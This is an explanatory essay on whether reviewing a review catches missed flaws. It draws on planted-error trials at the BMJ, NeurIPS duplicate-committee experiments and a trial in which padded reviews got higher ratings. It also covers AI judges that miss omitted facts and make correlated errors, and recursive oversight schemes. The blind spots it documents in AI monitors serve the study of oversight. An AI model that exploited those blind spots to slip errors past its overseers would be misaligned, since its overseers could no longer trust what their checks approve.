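# Does reviewing a review catch what the first reviewer missed?

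## What a second look can find, and how to measure it

In peer review, specialists examine another specialist's work before people rely on it. Journals and conferences use it to choose papers, and AI developers now use a version in which one model grades another's output. Reviewers make mistakes, so someone often checks their reviews too. A *first-order review* evaluates the work itself, such as a paper, a proof or an AI model's answer. A *second-order review* evaluates a first-order review, and the second reviewer may or may not go back to the original work.

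### Three ways to check a review

In a hypothetical paper, the authors report that their program for detecting tumours in medical scans is right 95% of the time. That figure is too high because many patients had several scans, and the authors used some of a patient's scans to train the program and others to test it, so the program had partly learned to recognise patients. A paragraph on data preparation shows the overlap. The reviewer praises the writing, asks for a comparison with an older program, complains that the authors never state how many patients they studied, although a table gives the number, and recommends acceptance.

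The complaint about patient numbers is a *false alarm*, an error that a review reports but the work does not contain. The overlap between training and test scans is a *miss*, an error in the work that the review does not report.

One person might now carry out an *audit of the review*, judging what the reviewer wrote. The false alarm is on the page, so the auditor can doubt it, ask for evidence or check the table in the paper. The miss leaves no trace in the review. The reviewer could have written the same words about a perfectly sound paper, so an auditor who reads only the review cannot tell whether the reviewer missed a flaw. At most, the auditor can notice that the review never mentions how the authors divided their scans, a step where papers of this kind often go wrong. That is a good reason to open the paper, but the auditor would still have to find the flaw there.

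In a *fresh review*, another person reviews the paper without having seen the first review. This reviewer can read the telltale paragraph, but may miss the overlap as the first reviewer did. In an *adjudication*, a third person weighs several reviews to reach a decision. If one reviewer in three reported the overlap, the adjudicator can read about it and must decide whom to believe. If none did, an adjudicator who reads only the reviews is as badly placed to find it as the auditor.

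*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a real error of this invisible kind. A user asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they did not settle the question, although one of them gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot. An AI judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in all three runs, but it flagged the answer once it could read the passages. On a larger benchmark, three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. An auditor who cannot see the reviewed work is in the same position, and a cleverer auditor would not do much better.

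Access to the source is not always enough, either. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave AI judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note in which one fact had been removed, added or altered. They paired each flawed note with a clean version and counted how often a judge scored the flawed one lower. Across eight judge designs, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for removed facts, where 0.5 is again chance. Neither rewording the instructions nor taking votes produced usable detection of removed facts. Making the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did help, because the judge had to work out what a good note would contain before trusting the one it was given. Even so, the more sensitive of two such methods caught only 37% of the notes with a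 missing fact.

People may be better at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as they caught objective errors. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a limit that applies to any reader. Suppose a reviewer must check a list of acceptable answers and can learn, with perfect reliability, whether any answer they think of belongs on it. The reviewer can remove every wrong entry but cannot be certain that the list is complete unless they can run through all possible answers. They can still notice a gap, as the auditor of the tumour paper might.

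### The conditional catch rate

What a second look adds is its *conditional catch rate*: of the errors the first review missed, the share that the second look finds.

conditional catch rate = errors that only the second look found ÷ all errors that the first review missed

The denominator of that fraction includes errors that both reviewers missed, and for ordinary work nobody knows how many of those there are. Researchers get around this by deliberately adding errors to a work, called *planted errors*, so they can count the misses, or by studying papers whose errors were discovered later.

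Rating the first review does not show how many of its misses a second review would catch. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) proposes a way to score critiques written by AI models. Its precision score is the share of a critique's statements that are factual, which a checker can verify one at a time. Its recall score is the share of the points in a reference critique that the critique also covers, so a rater without a reference critique cannot count misses. Even a perfectly accurate rating would describe only the first review, not what a second reader would find.

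Agreement between reviewers is a worse guide, because it can move in the wrong direction. Suppose a stack of papers contains 100 flaws, all equally easy to find, and two reviewers working independently each find 30 of them. The second reviewer finds 30% of the 70 flaws the first missed, which is 21, so together they find 51.

Now suppose that half the flaws each have a 60% chance of being found by any given reviewer, and that no reviewer ever finds the other half. One reviewer still finds 30, so nobody who tested the reviewers singly would see any difference. But of the 70 flaws left over, a second reviewer could find only 20, and no reviewer will find the other 50. The second reviewer finds 12 of the 20, so the pair finds 42 in total, and the conditional catch rate is 12 out of 70, or 17%. A third reviewer would add about five more flaws, and no number of reviewers would find more than 50.

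| Out of 100 flaws | All equally easy to find | Half never found |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer finds | 30 | 30 |
| Two reviewers find between them | 51 | 42 |
| Both find | 9 | 18 |
| Both miss | 49 | 58 |
| The two agree on | 58 | 76 |
| Conditional catch rate | 30% | 17% |

The reviewers agree more often when the second one is less useful, because every flaw they both miss counts as an agreement, so two reviewers who found nothing would agree perfectly.

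The same problem affects a well-known method for estimating how many errors remain. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces it to Petersen, who devised it in 1896 to count fish migrating into a Danish fjord. George Pólya suggested in 1975 that it would work for proofreading. If a text has *e* errors and two proofreaders catch shares *p* and *q* of them, the first finds about *pe* errors and the second about *qe*. If they work independently, about *pqe* errors appear on both lists. Multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the number of errors they share therefore gives about *e*. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) proves that this estimate is very likely to be close when the proofreaders are independent and the text has many errors.

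In the first version of the example, the method gives 30 × 30 ÷ 9 = 100, which is correct. In the second, it gives 30 × 30 ÷ 18 = 50. An editor who trusted that figure would believe that the first reviewer had missed 20 flaws and the second had caught 12 of them, a conditional catch rate of 60%. The true rate is 17%. The overlap is large because both reviewers found the same easy flaws, though it looks like thoroughness.

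The estimate can also go wrong in less extreme cases. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, observed that most readers spot "adn" far more easily than a misspelling in a long German journal title. If *p* is the chance that one reading catches a particular error, the share of errors left after *k* readings is the average of (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* varies between errors and there is more than one reading, that share is larger than it would be if every error had the average *p*. In one of Tierney's cases, where readers catch 90% of errors on average, assuming the same *p* for every error understates the remaining errors by a factor of about 2 after two readings and 22 after four.

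### Shared blind spots

A *shared blind spot* is an error that both reviewers miss for the same reason, so adding the second helps little. In the 1980s, software engineers hoped that programs written separately to the same specification would fail on different inputs, but they found that some inputs are hard for everyone. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) recounts that history and adds a purer case, from a system that processes a catalogue of satellites. Two supposedly independent checks imported the same table of status codes. Some entries were wrong, so both checks made the same errors, and no input could have made them disagree about a code. The errors surfaced on a second pass over the data, partly through reading the catalogue's own definitions of the codes. Until then, the builders had inferred the codes' meanings from the data.

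AI models, too, often make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges pick the better of two responses where a trusted answer was known. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At an error rate of about 8%, that correlation implies that when one judge is wrong, a second has only about a 40% chance of being right, so its overall accuracy of 92% is a poor guide to how often it would catch the first judge's mistakes.

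The evidence is mixed on whether a judge from another company would help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference on their main test, where the error correlation was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models from Google. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the small models make many more mistakes of their own, so they may still not be useful as second readers. A mixed panel of eleven judges voted slightly less accurately than the three leading models did (91.5% against 93.3%).

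### How peer review runs

A journal editor sends a manuscript to a few outside referees, reads their reports, and accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes. A revised version often goes back to the same referees. Machine learning researchers publish much of their work through conferences, which follow a similar process on a larger scale. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers and had 17,886 reviewers in 2026. Reviewers read their assigned papers and recommend a decision on each. An *area chair* reads a paper's reviews, leads the discussion, writes a meta-review that draws the reviews together, and also recommends a decision. ICML had 1,728 area chairs, or about one for every 14 papers. Senior area chairs supervise the area chairs and discuss borderline papers,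 and program chairs make the final decisions.

Editors and area chairs are therefore adjudicators, and how closely they read the paper itself varies. The *2025 Area Chair (AC) Guidelines* (2025) of NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, tell chairs to know the technical content of all their papers. They call for a careful reading of the paper when the reviewers cannot reach a consensus, and for a summary up to the standard of a full review when a chair wants to overrule unanimous referees. This is a sensible way to ration effort, but a flaw that every reviewer missed causes no disagreement, so it doesn't trigger the closer reading that might expose it. For 2026, NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) added an early meta-review, in which the chair lists the critical concerns before the authors reply, so that they know they need not worry about the rest. A flaw that no reviewer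 has raised is unlikely to make that list. ICML also expects reviewers to read the whole body of a paper but not necessarily its appendices, so all of them could miss an error there.

### Recursive oversight

*Recursive oversight* means supervising AI through layers of evaluation, where people or other AI models evaluate both the work and the evaluations of it. It relies on the hope that checking work is easier than producing it, and that checking a check is easier still. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) states the second claim as a hypothesis. If both are true, people could supervise systems whose work they could not do or even judge unaided.

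The idea goes back to three proposals from 2018. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI agents argue for competing answers in front of a human judge. The judge may be unable to see the flaw in an answer, so a second agent points it out. That criticism may be wrong, so the first agent replies, and the exchange continues until the dispute comes down to something the judge can decide. The scheme rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper left for experiments to test. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI model answer those, and the person combines the results. The next version of the model then trains on the combined answer. The paper's experiments used five toy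 problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made the third proposal, recursive reward modelling, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. A person trains an AI assistant on narrow tasks, uses its help to evaluate and train a more capable one, and repeats the process. One of their examples is an AI that writes research papers, with a second AI to review them. They argued that research is often much easier to assess than to produce, and noted that peer reviewers assess it routinely.

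The supporting analogy from computer science doesn't show that missed flaws are easy to catch. Leike and colleagues note that finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once can take an extremely long time, while checking a proposed trip is quick. A reported flaw is like a proposed trip, because the checker can look at it. The claim that there are no other flaws is like the claim that no such trip exists, and nobody knows a comparably quick way to check that.

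These proposals are still largely research programmes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical, with little testing at scale. Leike and colleagues left open whether one assistant's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next. They also warned that the evaluation has to cover every aspect of a task, because training could push a neglected aspect in any direction. They suggested having one AI agent list what to assess and another look for what the list leaves out.

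## Do ratings of reviews track the flaws the reviews found?

Editors often rate the reviews they receive. Some journals and conferences use these ratings to give awards to their best reviewers, and researchers commonly judge changes to peer review by whether they raise the ratings. Rating a review is a form of audit, but the review doesn't show which flaws the reviewer missed. Careful reviewers may still write in a recognisable way, so a low rating could indicate that a reviewer missed a lot. Trials with planted errors can test whether it does.

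### What *BMJ* reviewers missed

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) ran a large trial of this kind at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and reported it in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*. They took three published papers, each reporting a randomised trial of a way to organise medical care, and disguised them by removing the authors' names and changing the titles. They then added nine major and five minor errors to each paper. The 607 reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study and had three weeks to review each one. Between 418 and 522 of them examined each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on the failings of peer review.

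Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) later reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that the reviewers found, on average, 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% each time. The error they caught most often was biased randomisation. In a randomised trial, chance should decide who gets which treatment; otherwise, the groups may differ from the start. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Schroter and colleagues warned editors not to assume that reviewers will catch most major errors, particularly those concerned with the context of a study.

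These averages set an upper limit on what a fresh review could have added. If an editor had sent the first paper to a second reviewer picked at random from the same group, and every error were equally easy to find, the second reviewer would have found, on average, 29% of the errors the first had missed. Some errors were easier to find than others, so the actual share must have been lower. Two reviewers would therefore have left at least 4.6 of the nine major errors unreported on average, and three would have left at least 3.3.

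Counting errors in this way can underrate a reviewer who stops after finding enough to reject a paper. Trisha Greenhalgh, a medical researcher, unknowingly took part in another *BMJ* experiment when she reviewed a paper with eight planted errors. In a letter to Times Higher Education, she recalled telling the journal that the paper had several fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. She listed three and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted. A count would have given her at most three out of eight, although she had told the editors all they needed to know. Schroter and colleagues also thought that some of their reviewers might have stopped once they had found enough to condemn a paper.

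However, stopping early can't explain why the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than the rest. Among untrained reviewers, 24% did not recommend rejecting the second paper, which the researchers had made bad enough that rejection was the most appropriate verdict. The unlisted flaws also matter because authors who receive a list of three problems may fix only those three and send the paper to another journal.

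How many flaws a reviewer finds also depends on the paper's conclusion. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, describes an experiment by Emerson, Warme and colleagues in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals assessed a report of a clinical trial. The report had two versions, which differed only in whether they said the treatment made a difference. Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference, and they gave the positive version higher marks for methods, although the methods were the same. This bias could plausibly lead reviewers to miss the same flaws, since a result that pleases one reviewer may well please the next.

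### Training changed the error counts more than the ratings

The *BMJ* trial mainly tested training. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. A second group received similar material to study at home, and a control group received nothing. Two editors independently rated every review with an eight-item questionnaire, which covers how well the review discusses the paper's methods and whether its comments are constructive and backed by reasons. Separately, two researchers counted the planted major errors each review reported. It is rare for a trial to have both a rating and an error count for the same reviews, as this one does.

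On the second paper, two to three months after the training, the groups compared as follows.

| Second paper | No training | Workshop | Home package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors reported, out of 9 | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Editors' rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.56 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Recommended rejection | 76% | 84% | 92% |

Reviewers who used the home training package reported one more major error than the control group, an increase of 47%. Their reviews were rated 0.29 higher, less than the 0.4 that the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest difference that would matter to an editor. Someone who saw only the ratings could reasonably have concluded that the training had no worthwhile effect.

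Part of that contrast comes from the scales. Reviewers differed widely in how many errors they found (a standard deviation of about 1.9 on the first paper) and less widely in their ratings (0.73). In standard deviations, the home package raised error-finding by about 0.5 and ratings by about 0.4, while the workshop raised error-finding by about 0.4 and ratings by only 0.2. Ratings rose both times, but they would have been a poor way to compare the workshop with the package, because the two groups found similar numbers of errors.

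A similar gap appeared between reviewers who dropped out after the first paper and those who continued. The dropouts found an average of 2.11 major errors and the others 2.67, a difference too large to put down to chance. The editors rated the two groups 2.60 and 2.73, a difference that could easily have been chance.

The two people counting errors also agreed with each other far more than the two editors did. Schroter and colleagues report agreement of 0.91 for the error counts and 0.65 for the ratings, where 1 is perfect. The counters had a list of the planted errors, which editors of ordinary papers don't have. *Development and Validation of a Scoring Rubric for Editorial Evaluation* notes that earlier attempts to make editors' scoring of reviews consistent achieved only modest agreement.

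The benefit of training did not last. On the third paper, about six months after training, the trained groups reported 3.37 and 3.18 major errors, compared with 2.71 for the control group, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's initial performance. The ratings no longer differed either. Most of the trained reviewers had expected their reviews to improve.

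Other attempts to improve reviewers have done no better. In *Effect of written feedback by editors on quality of reviews* (2002), Callaham, Knopp and Gallagher randomly assigned some reviewers with middling or low ratings to receive written feedback from editors. The control group received only the other reviewers' reports and the editor's decision letter. Schroter and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, wrote that neither written feedback nor voluntary training sessions affected review quality. A 2016 meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reached the same conclusion about training. Longer training may work better. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* (2023) reports that editors give higher ratings to reviewers with a background in statistics or epidemiology, although these reviewers may differ from others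 in many ways besides training.

Most trials measure the quality of a review by asking editors to rate it, but according to the 2016 meta-analysis, some of the scales they use may not be valid. In the *BMJ* trial, reviewers found up to 47% more of the major errors while the ratings of their reviews barely changed. A trial that measured only ratings could miss a gain of that size, so a finding of "no effect on review quality" is weaker evidence than it seems that reviewers still missed as many errors as before.

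### When editors' ratings met planted flaws

*Reliability of editors' subjective quality ratings of peer reviews of manuscripts* (Callaham, Baxt and colleagues, 1998) tested whether reviewers whom editors rate highly find more flaws. For three and a half years, a journal's editors rated each review from 1 to 5 on their own judgement. The data covered 4,161 reviews of 973 manuscripts by 395 reviewers, each of whom had reviewed at least three. Of these reviewers, 124 also reviewed a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. The researchers could then compare reviewers' average ratings on real manuscripts with the number of flaws they reported in the fictitious one.

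The correlation between reviewers' average rating and the number of flaws they reported was 0.53, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect straight-line relation. Differences in average rating therefore account for about 28% (0.53 squared) of the variation in flaw counts. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones.

A correlation of 0.53 means that if an editor picks two reviewers at random, the one with the higher average rating will also find more flaws about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This assumes that ratings and flaw counts both follow roughly bell-shaped curves. Ratings can help an editor choose between two reviewers, but an editor who relies on them will choose wrong about one time in three.

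These ratings had two advantages over a single rating. First, reviewers in the study had written about ten reviews each, so averaging their ratings reduced the effect of luck considerably. Callaham and colleagues attributed only 20% of the variation in individual ratings to the reviewer, which suggests that one rating of one review would be a much weaker guide. Second, the editors could compare more than four reviews per manuscript, which an auditor with only one review cannot do. When one reviewer reported a serious flaw and another did not mention it, an editor could see the omission and mark the second reviewer down.

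Two simpler measures tracked flaws less well than editors' ratings did. Callaham and colleagues looked at how often a reviewer recommended acceptance and how often the reviewer's recommendation matched the editor's final decision. Both measures correlated poorly with editors' ratings and with the number of flaws reported. They concluded that journals could not use either as a substitute for rating the reviews.

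So editors' ratings carry information about who finds flaws, which helps an editor decide whom to trust or ask for a fresh review. Suppose that poorly rated reviewers find two flaws in ten, highly rated ones find four, and all the flaws are equally easy to find. An editor can then expect a highly rated second reviewer to find 40% of what the first one missed, and a poorly rated one to find 20%. But the highly rated reviewer still misses six flaws in ten, and an editor can't tell from the rating which six, so someone has to go back to the paper to find them.

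### What happens when a review is longer but no better

Reviews that find more flaws could get higher ratings because raters check their substance, or because raters respond to something else that good reviews usually have, such as length. A reviewer who has found six problems needs more words than one who has found two.

In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023, published in *PLOS ONE* in April 2025), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues tested how a review's length affected its rating at NeurIPS 2022. They chose ten papers, picked one review of each at random, and wrote a longer version by hand, taking care not to improve it. They began each text box with a sentence stating the box's purpose, repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, and restated the reviewer's multiple-choice answers in words. The average review grew from 268 words to 755.

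One of the ten was about a method for training models that keep working when the data change. The original review opened with what the paper proposed, then listed three weaknesses. The padded version began "Let me begin my review by providing some context", then restated the paper's claims in a long paragraph before announcing that the strengths and weaknesses would come next.

Each of 458 evaluators was then randomly assigned to see either the original or the padded version of one review. All of them had been reviewers or meta-reviewers for NeurIPS 2022 but had not handled the paper, so they could not recognise that the review had been altered. They had access to the paper. They rated the review overall from 1 to 7, and rated their agreement with four statements about it on a five-point scale.

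The original reviews scored 3.73 on average and the padded ones 4.29. To measure the effect in a way that does not depend on the spacing of the scale, the researchers compared pairs of evaluations. Each review had about 23 evaluations of the short version and 23 of the long one, which makes more than 500 possible pairs. They counted the pairs in which the long version had the higher score, with ties counting as half:

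τ = (pairs where the long version scored higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

If length made no difference, τ would be 0.5. It was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.69), which means that an evaluator who saw the padded version would give a higher score than one who saw the original about 64% of the time, with ties broken at random. Meta-reviewers, whose job at the conference includes weighing reviews, were only slightly less affected than ordinary reviewers (0.61 against 0.65), and with 124 meta-reviewers in the trial, that difference could be chance.

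| What evaluators judged | τ | Gain from padding, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (7-point scale) | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Coverage (5-point scale) | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Constructiveness (5-point scale) | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Substantiation (5-point scale) | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Understanding of the paper (5-point scale) | 0.57 | 0.25 |

Padding raised scores most for coverage, where evaluators judged whether "the review covers all the required aspects". Of the four criteria, this one comes closest to measuring what the reviewer left out. The padded reviews had the same omissions as the originals, but evaluators rated them noticeably more complete.

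The evaluators' ratings were partly understandable, because the instructions described coverage as commenting adequately on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and on its strengths and weaknesses. A padded review that spells out "soundness: good" in a sentence seems to comment on soundness, even if the same answer already appeared in a box further down. The careless reviewer of the tumour-detection paper could also have met this standard by writing a few sentences under each heading, without mentioning the overlapping scans. None of the four statements covers whether the review found the paper's errors. The one on substantiation does cover whether objective arguments are correct, which would help an evaluator mark down a review for a false alarm.

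There is some reason to treat length as a sign of care. Goldberg and colleagues cite research in which accepted journal articles that had received longer reviews later received more citations. When nobody is padding, a rater in a hurry may do reasonably well by favouring the longer review. But raters in this trial also had the paper and could have checked how much of the review was new, and length still affected their scores.

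### Agreement between raters, and what authors like

Outside the padding trial, Goldberg and colleagues collected 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 real NeurIPS reviews from 7,740 people. The evaluators included meta-reviewers, fellow reviewers of the same papers, outsiders with relevant expertise and the papers' own authors. When two people had evaluated the same two reviews, they disagreed about which was better 28% to 32% of the time, excluding ties. Random scoring would give 50%. Reviewers ranking papers at NeurIPS 2016 disagreed at a similar rate, so people were no more consistent in judging reviews than in judging papers.

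The researchers also fitted a statistical model that splits each rating into three parts: the review's own quality, the evaluator's general leniency or harshness, and a remainder specific to that evaluator's view of that review. They estimated that the review's own quality accounts for only about a third of the variation in ratings by fellow reviewers, and the remainder for about half. When other researchers fitted the same kind of model to ratings of papers at NeurIPS 2014, the paper's own quality accounted for about 45% of the variation.

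Even that third may not reflect the kind of quality an editor cares about. In the model, a review's quality is whatever makes evaluators in general rate it above other reviews. If they all prefer long reviews, a review's length becomes part of its estimated quality. This effect could be sizable, since padding a review raised its rating by 0.56 points and the model's estimate of quality has a standard deviation of about 0.76 points. Averaging ratings from more evaluators would cancel out their individual quirks but not a preference they share.

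Authors' ratings of reviews of their own papers are especially doubtful because authors tend to favour reviews that recommend acceptance. Goldberg and colleagues compared pairs of reviews that the same author had rated for the same paper, where one recommended acceptance and the other rejection. They kept only pairs of similar length that other people had rated within a point of each other. Across these 418 pairs, authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher on average (τ = 0.82). They also rated favourable reviews higher on all four criteria, including coverage and substantiation. Meta-reviewers, fellow reviewers and outside experts showed no strong trend of this kind.

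Authors know their own papers well, so some may have been right that a hostile reviewer had misunderstood the work in a way outsiders did not notice. But this seems unlikely to explain a gap of 1.4 points. If authors do mark down reviews for recommending rejection, they could give lower ratings to the reviews that found more flaws. In the *BMJ* trial, reviewers who recommended rejection had found more of the planted errors. A journal that rewarded reviewers based on authors' ratings might therefore penalise those who had read most carefully.

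### How both results can be true

The two main studies measured different things. Callaham and colleagues had editors rate many reviews by the same person and then counted how many planted flaws that person found. In the padding trial, Goldberg and colleagues had volunteers rate one review each, but they could not count what reviewers had missed because they knew of no flaws in the papers. The volunteers also knew that they were in an experiment and that nothing depended on their ratings. Someone deciding on a real award might read more carefully, or might favor friends. The padding trial shows that a useless change to a review can raise its rating, but not how much finding more flaws would have raised it.

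Both results could hold even if editors rated reviews entirely by length. Reviewers who find more flaws usually have more to write, so ratings based on length would correlate with flaws found, as long as nobody wrote more for any other reason. Editors probably judge reviews better than that, since they know their field and can compare several reviews of one manuscript. But a correlation of 0.53 doesn't show how much better, and the padding trial suggests that length influences their ratings to some extent.

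Length bias matters more once reviewers know they are being rated. In a European Science Foundation survey cited by Goldberg and colleagues, more than 60% of 30 research funders routinely evaluated the quality of all their reviews, and some discarded those they judged poor. Reviewers who want a better rating can add 500 words of summary in minutes, whereas looking for another flaw may take hours. If many add the summary, ratings will become a worse guide to flaw-finding than they were in 1998, when reviewers had to type any padding themselves. In a later summary for the Peer Review Congress, the same researchers warned that length bias could also make AI-written reviews look more useful than they are.

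A trial could separate thoroughness from length by combining the two designs. Researchers would plant errors in a paper, collect reviews, pad some of the weaker ones and ask editors to rate them all. If editors mostly rate reviews on substance, a 250-word review that reports five of nine major errors should be rated higher than a 750-word review that reports two.

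## Two committees for the same paper: NeurIPS 2014 and 2021

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each committee had its own reviewers and area chair, so the two reviewed and adjudicated each paper independently. The organisers wanted to know how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. The results also give some idea of how often a second committee finds a serious error that the first missed, although the organisers did not set out to count such errors.

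### How the experiments worked

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the 2014 experiment, which they ran as the conference's program chairs. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random for review by two committees. They split the reviewers into two groups at random, but divided the area chairs by hand so that both groups had the right expertise. Each paper normally had at least three reviewers. The reviewers did not know which papers had a second committee, but the area chairs did, and so did the authors, who had to reply to two sets of reviews. Four papers dropped out, which left 166.

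By 2021, submissions had grown more than fivefold to 9,122, and many researchers complained that decisions had become more random. That year's program chairs repeated the experiment, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They assigned each chosen paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then copied the paper and randomly divided the chairs and reviewers between the two copies. A different senior area chair oversaw each copy. This time the area chairs did not know about the experiment either, and the copies carried ID numbers from withdrawn submissions so that nobody would spot them. Authors found out just before they received their reviews. The analysis covers the 882 duplicated papers still under review at that point.

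If only one committee recommended a paper, the conference still accepted it unless the other committee had found a fatal flaw. The chairs did not define "fatal flaw" for authors, but gave the example of "an error in a major result that cannot easily be fixed". Beygelzimer and colleagues counted the papers rejected under this rule, which makes the 2021 experiment more useful than the 2014 one for studying missed errors.

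### How often the committees disagreed

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers analysed | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of acceptances that the other committee did not share | 49% | 51% |
| Share of rejections that the other committee did not share | 18% | 15% |

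In 2021 the committees agreed on 77% of papers, which sounds high. But a conference that rejects most of its submissions would get a lot of agreement even if its committees drew lots. Suppose each committee accepts a share *p* of papers at random. The chance that the first accepts a paper and the second rejects it is *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance of the reverse is the same, so

chance disagreement = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

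The 2021 committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers on average. If they had chosen papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of them. They actually disagreed on 23.0%, which is 12.1 points lower, or about a third of the way from chance to full agreement. The 2014 committees did about as well, getting 31% of the way.

Even this slightly overstates how much the 2021 committees agreed. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) points out that authors withdrew both copies of 118 papers after seeing the reviews, so the committees had no chance to disagree about them. Without those papers, disagreement rises to 26.6%. The disagreement expected by chance also rises, to 38.7%, so the committees are again about 31% of the way from chance to full agreement.

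Researchers were most surprised by how often the committees disagreed about accepted papers. In 2021 the two committees made 401 acceptances between them, and in 203 cases (50.6%) the other committee did not accept the paper. If the conference had repeated its reviewing with different people, about half of its programme would have changed. Rejections were more stable, partly because most papers get rejected anyway. A rejected paper had only a 15% chance of acceptance by the other committee. If decisions had been random, the other committee would have rejected 77% of accepted papers and accepted 23% of rejected ones.

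About 60 of the 203 split decisions were close calls, based on area chairs' notes on whether each recommendation could move up or down a grade. Counting these as agreement lowers the disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. In 24 other cases, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so an area chair on either committee would have seen no dispute to prompt a closer reading of the paper.

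The committees agreed least about the best papers. One committee would have given a talk or other special billing to 29 papers and the other to 25, but only three papers were on both lists. In 26 cases, one committee chose a paper for a spotlight, the second-highest grade, and the other rejected it.

### How many disagreements exposed an error

In 2021, 302 of the 882 papers were accepted by at least one committee. The conference ultimately rejected four of these for a fatal flaw, including one that a committee had picked for a spotlight. For two more papers, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal but agreed on conditions that the authors had to meet, and the conference eventually accepted both.

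So a fatal flaw decided four of the 203 split decisions (2%), or six (3%) if the two disputed cases are included. The second committee did not accept half of the papers that the first had accepted, but a fatal flaw was the reason for only about 1% of them (4 of 401).

We can't calculate a conditional catch rate from this, because nobody knows how many of the accepted papers had fatal flaws. The second committees caught essentially all of the fatally flawed papers if those made up 1% of acceptances, but only one in twenty if they made up 20%.

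The four cases also leave out many errors that a reader would care about. An author can often fix a missing comparison or a wrong proof of a minor result, so these would probably not count as fatal. The program chairs had no reason to apply the test to a paper that both committees rejected, even if only one had found its main error. They made the final decision on which errors were fatal, under a rule that favoured acceptance.

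After the decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed, and asked what they now thought. In 48% of the answers, the chair said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, the chair thought the other committee had been right.

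Some chairs reported that one committee had found a significant problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or very similar earlier work. A fresh review is supposed to catch such problems. Beygelzimer and colleagues list these cases as one of three main types of disagreement, alongside borderline papers and real differences over a paper's value, but they don't say how many of these cases there were.

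The 7% is a poor substitute for that number. A chair whose committee had found the broken proof would likely stand by the committee's decision, so some of the successful catches are probably among the 45%. Other chairs in that group may have missed a flaw and been unwilling to change their minds. We could tell by comparing both chairs' answers about the same paper, but the survey drew answers about only 99 of the 203 papers, and from both committees for only 18. The chairs who answered may also have been more careful than those who didn't. And the 48% is higher than the share of split decisions that the chairs' own notes had marked as close (about 30%), so some chairs may have found a paper more borderline once they knew that another committee had disagreed with them.

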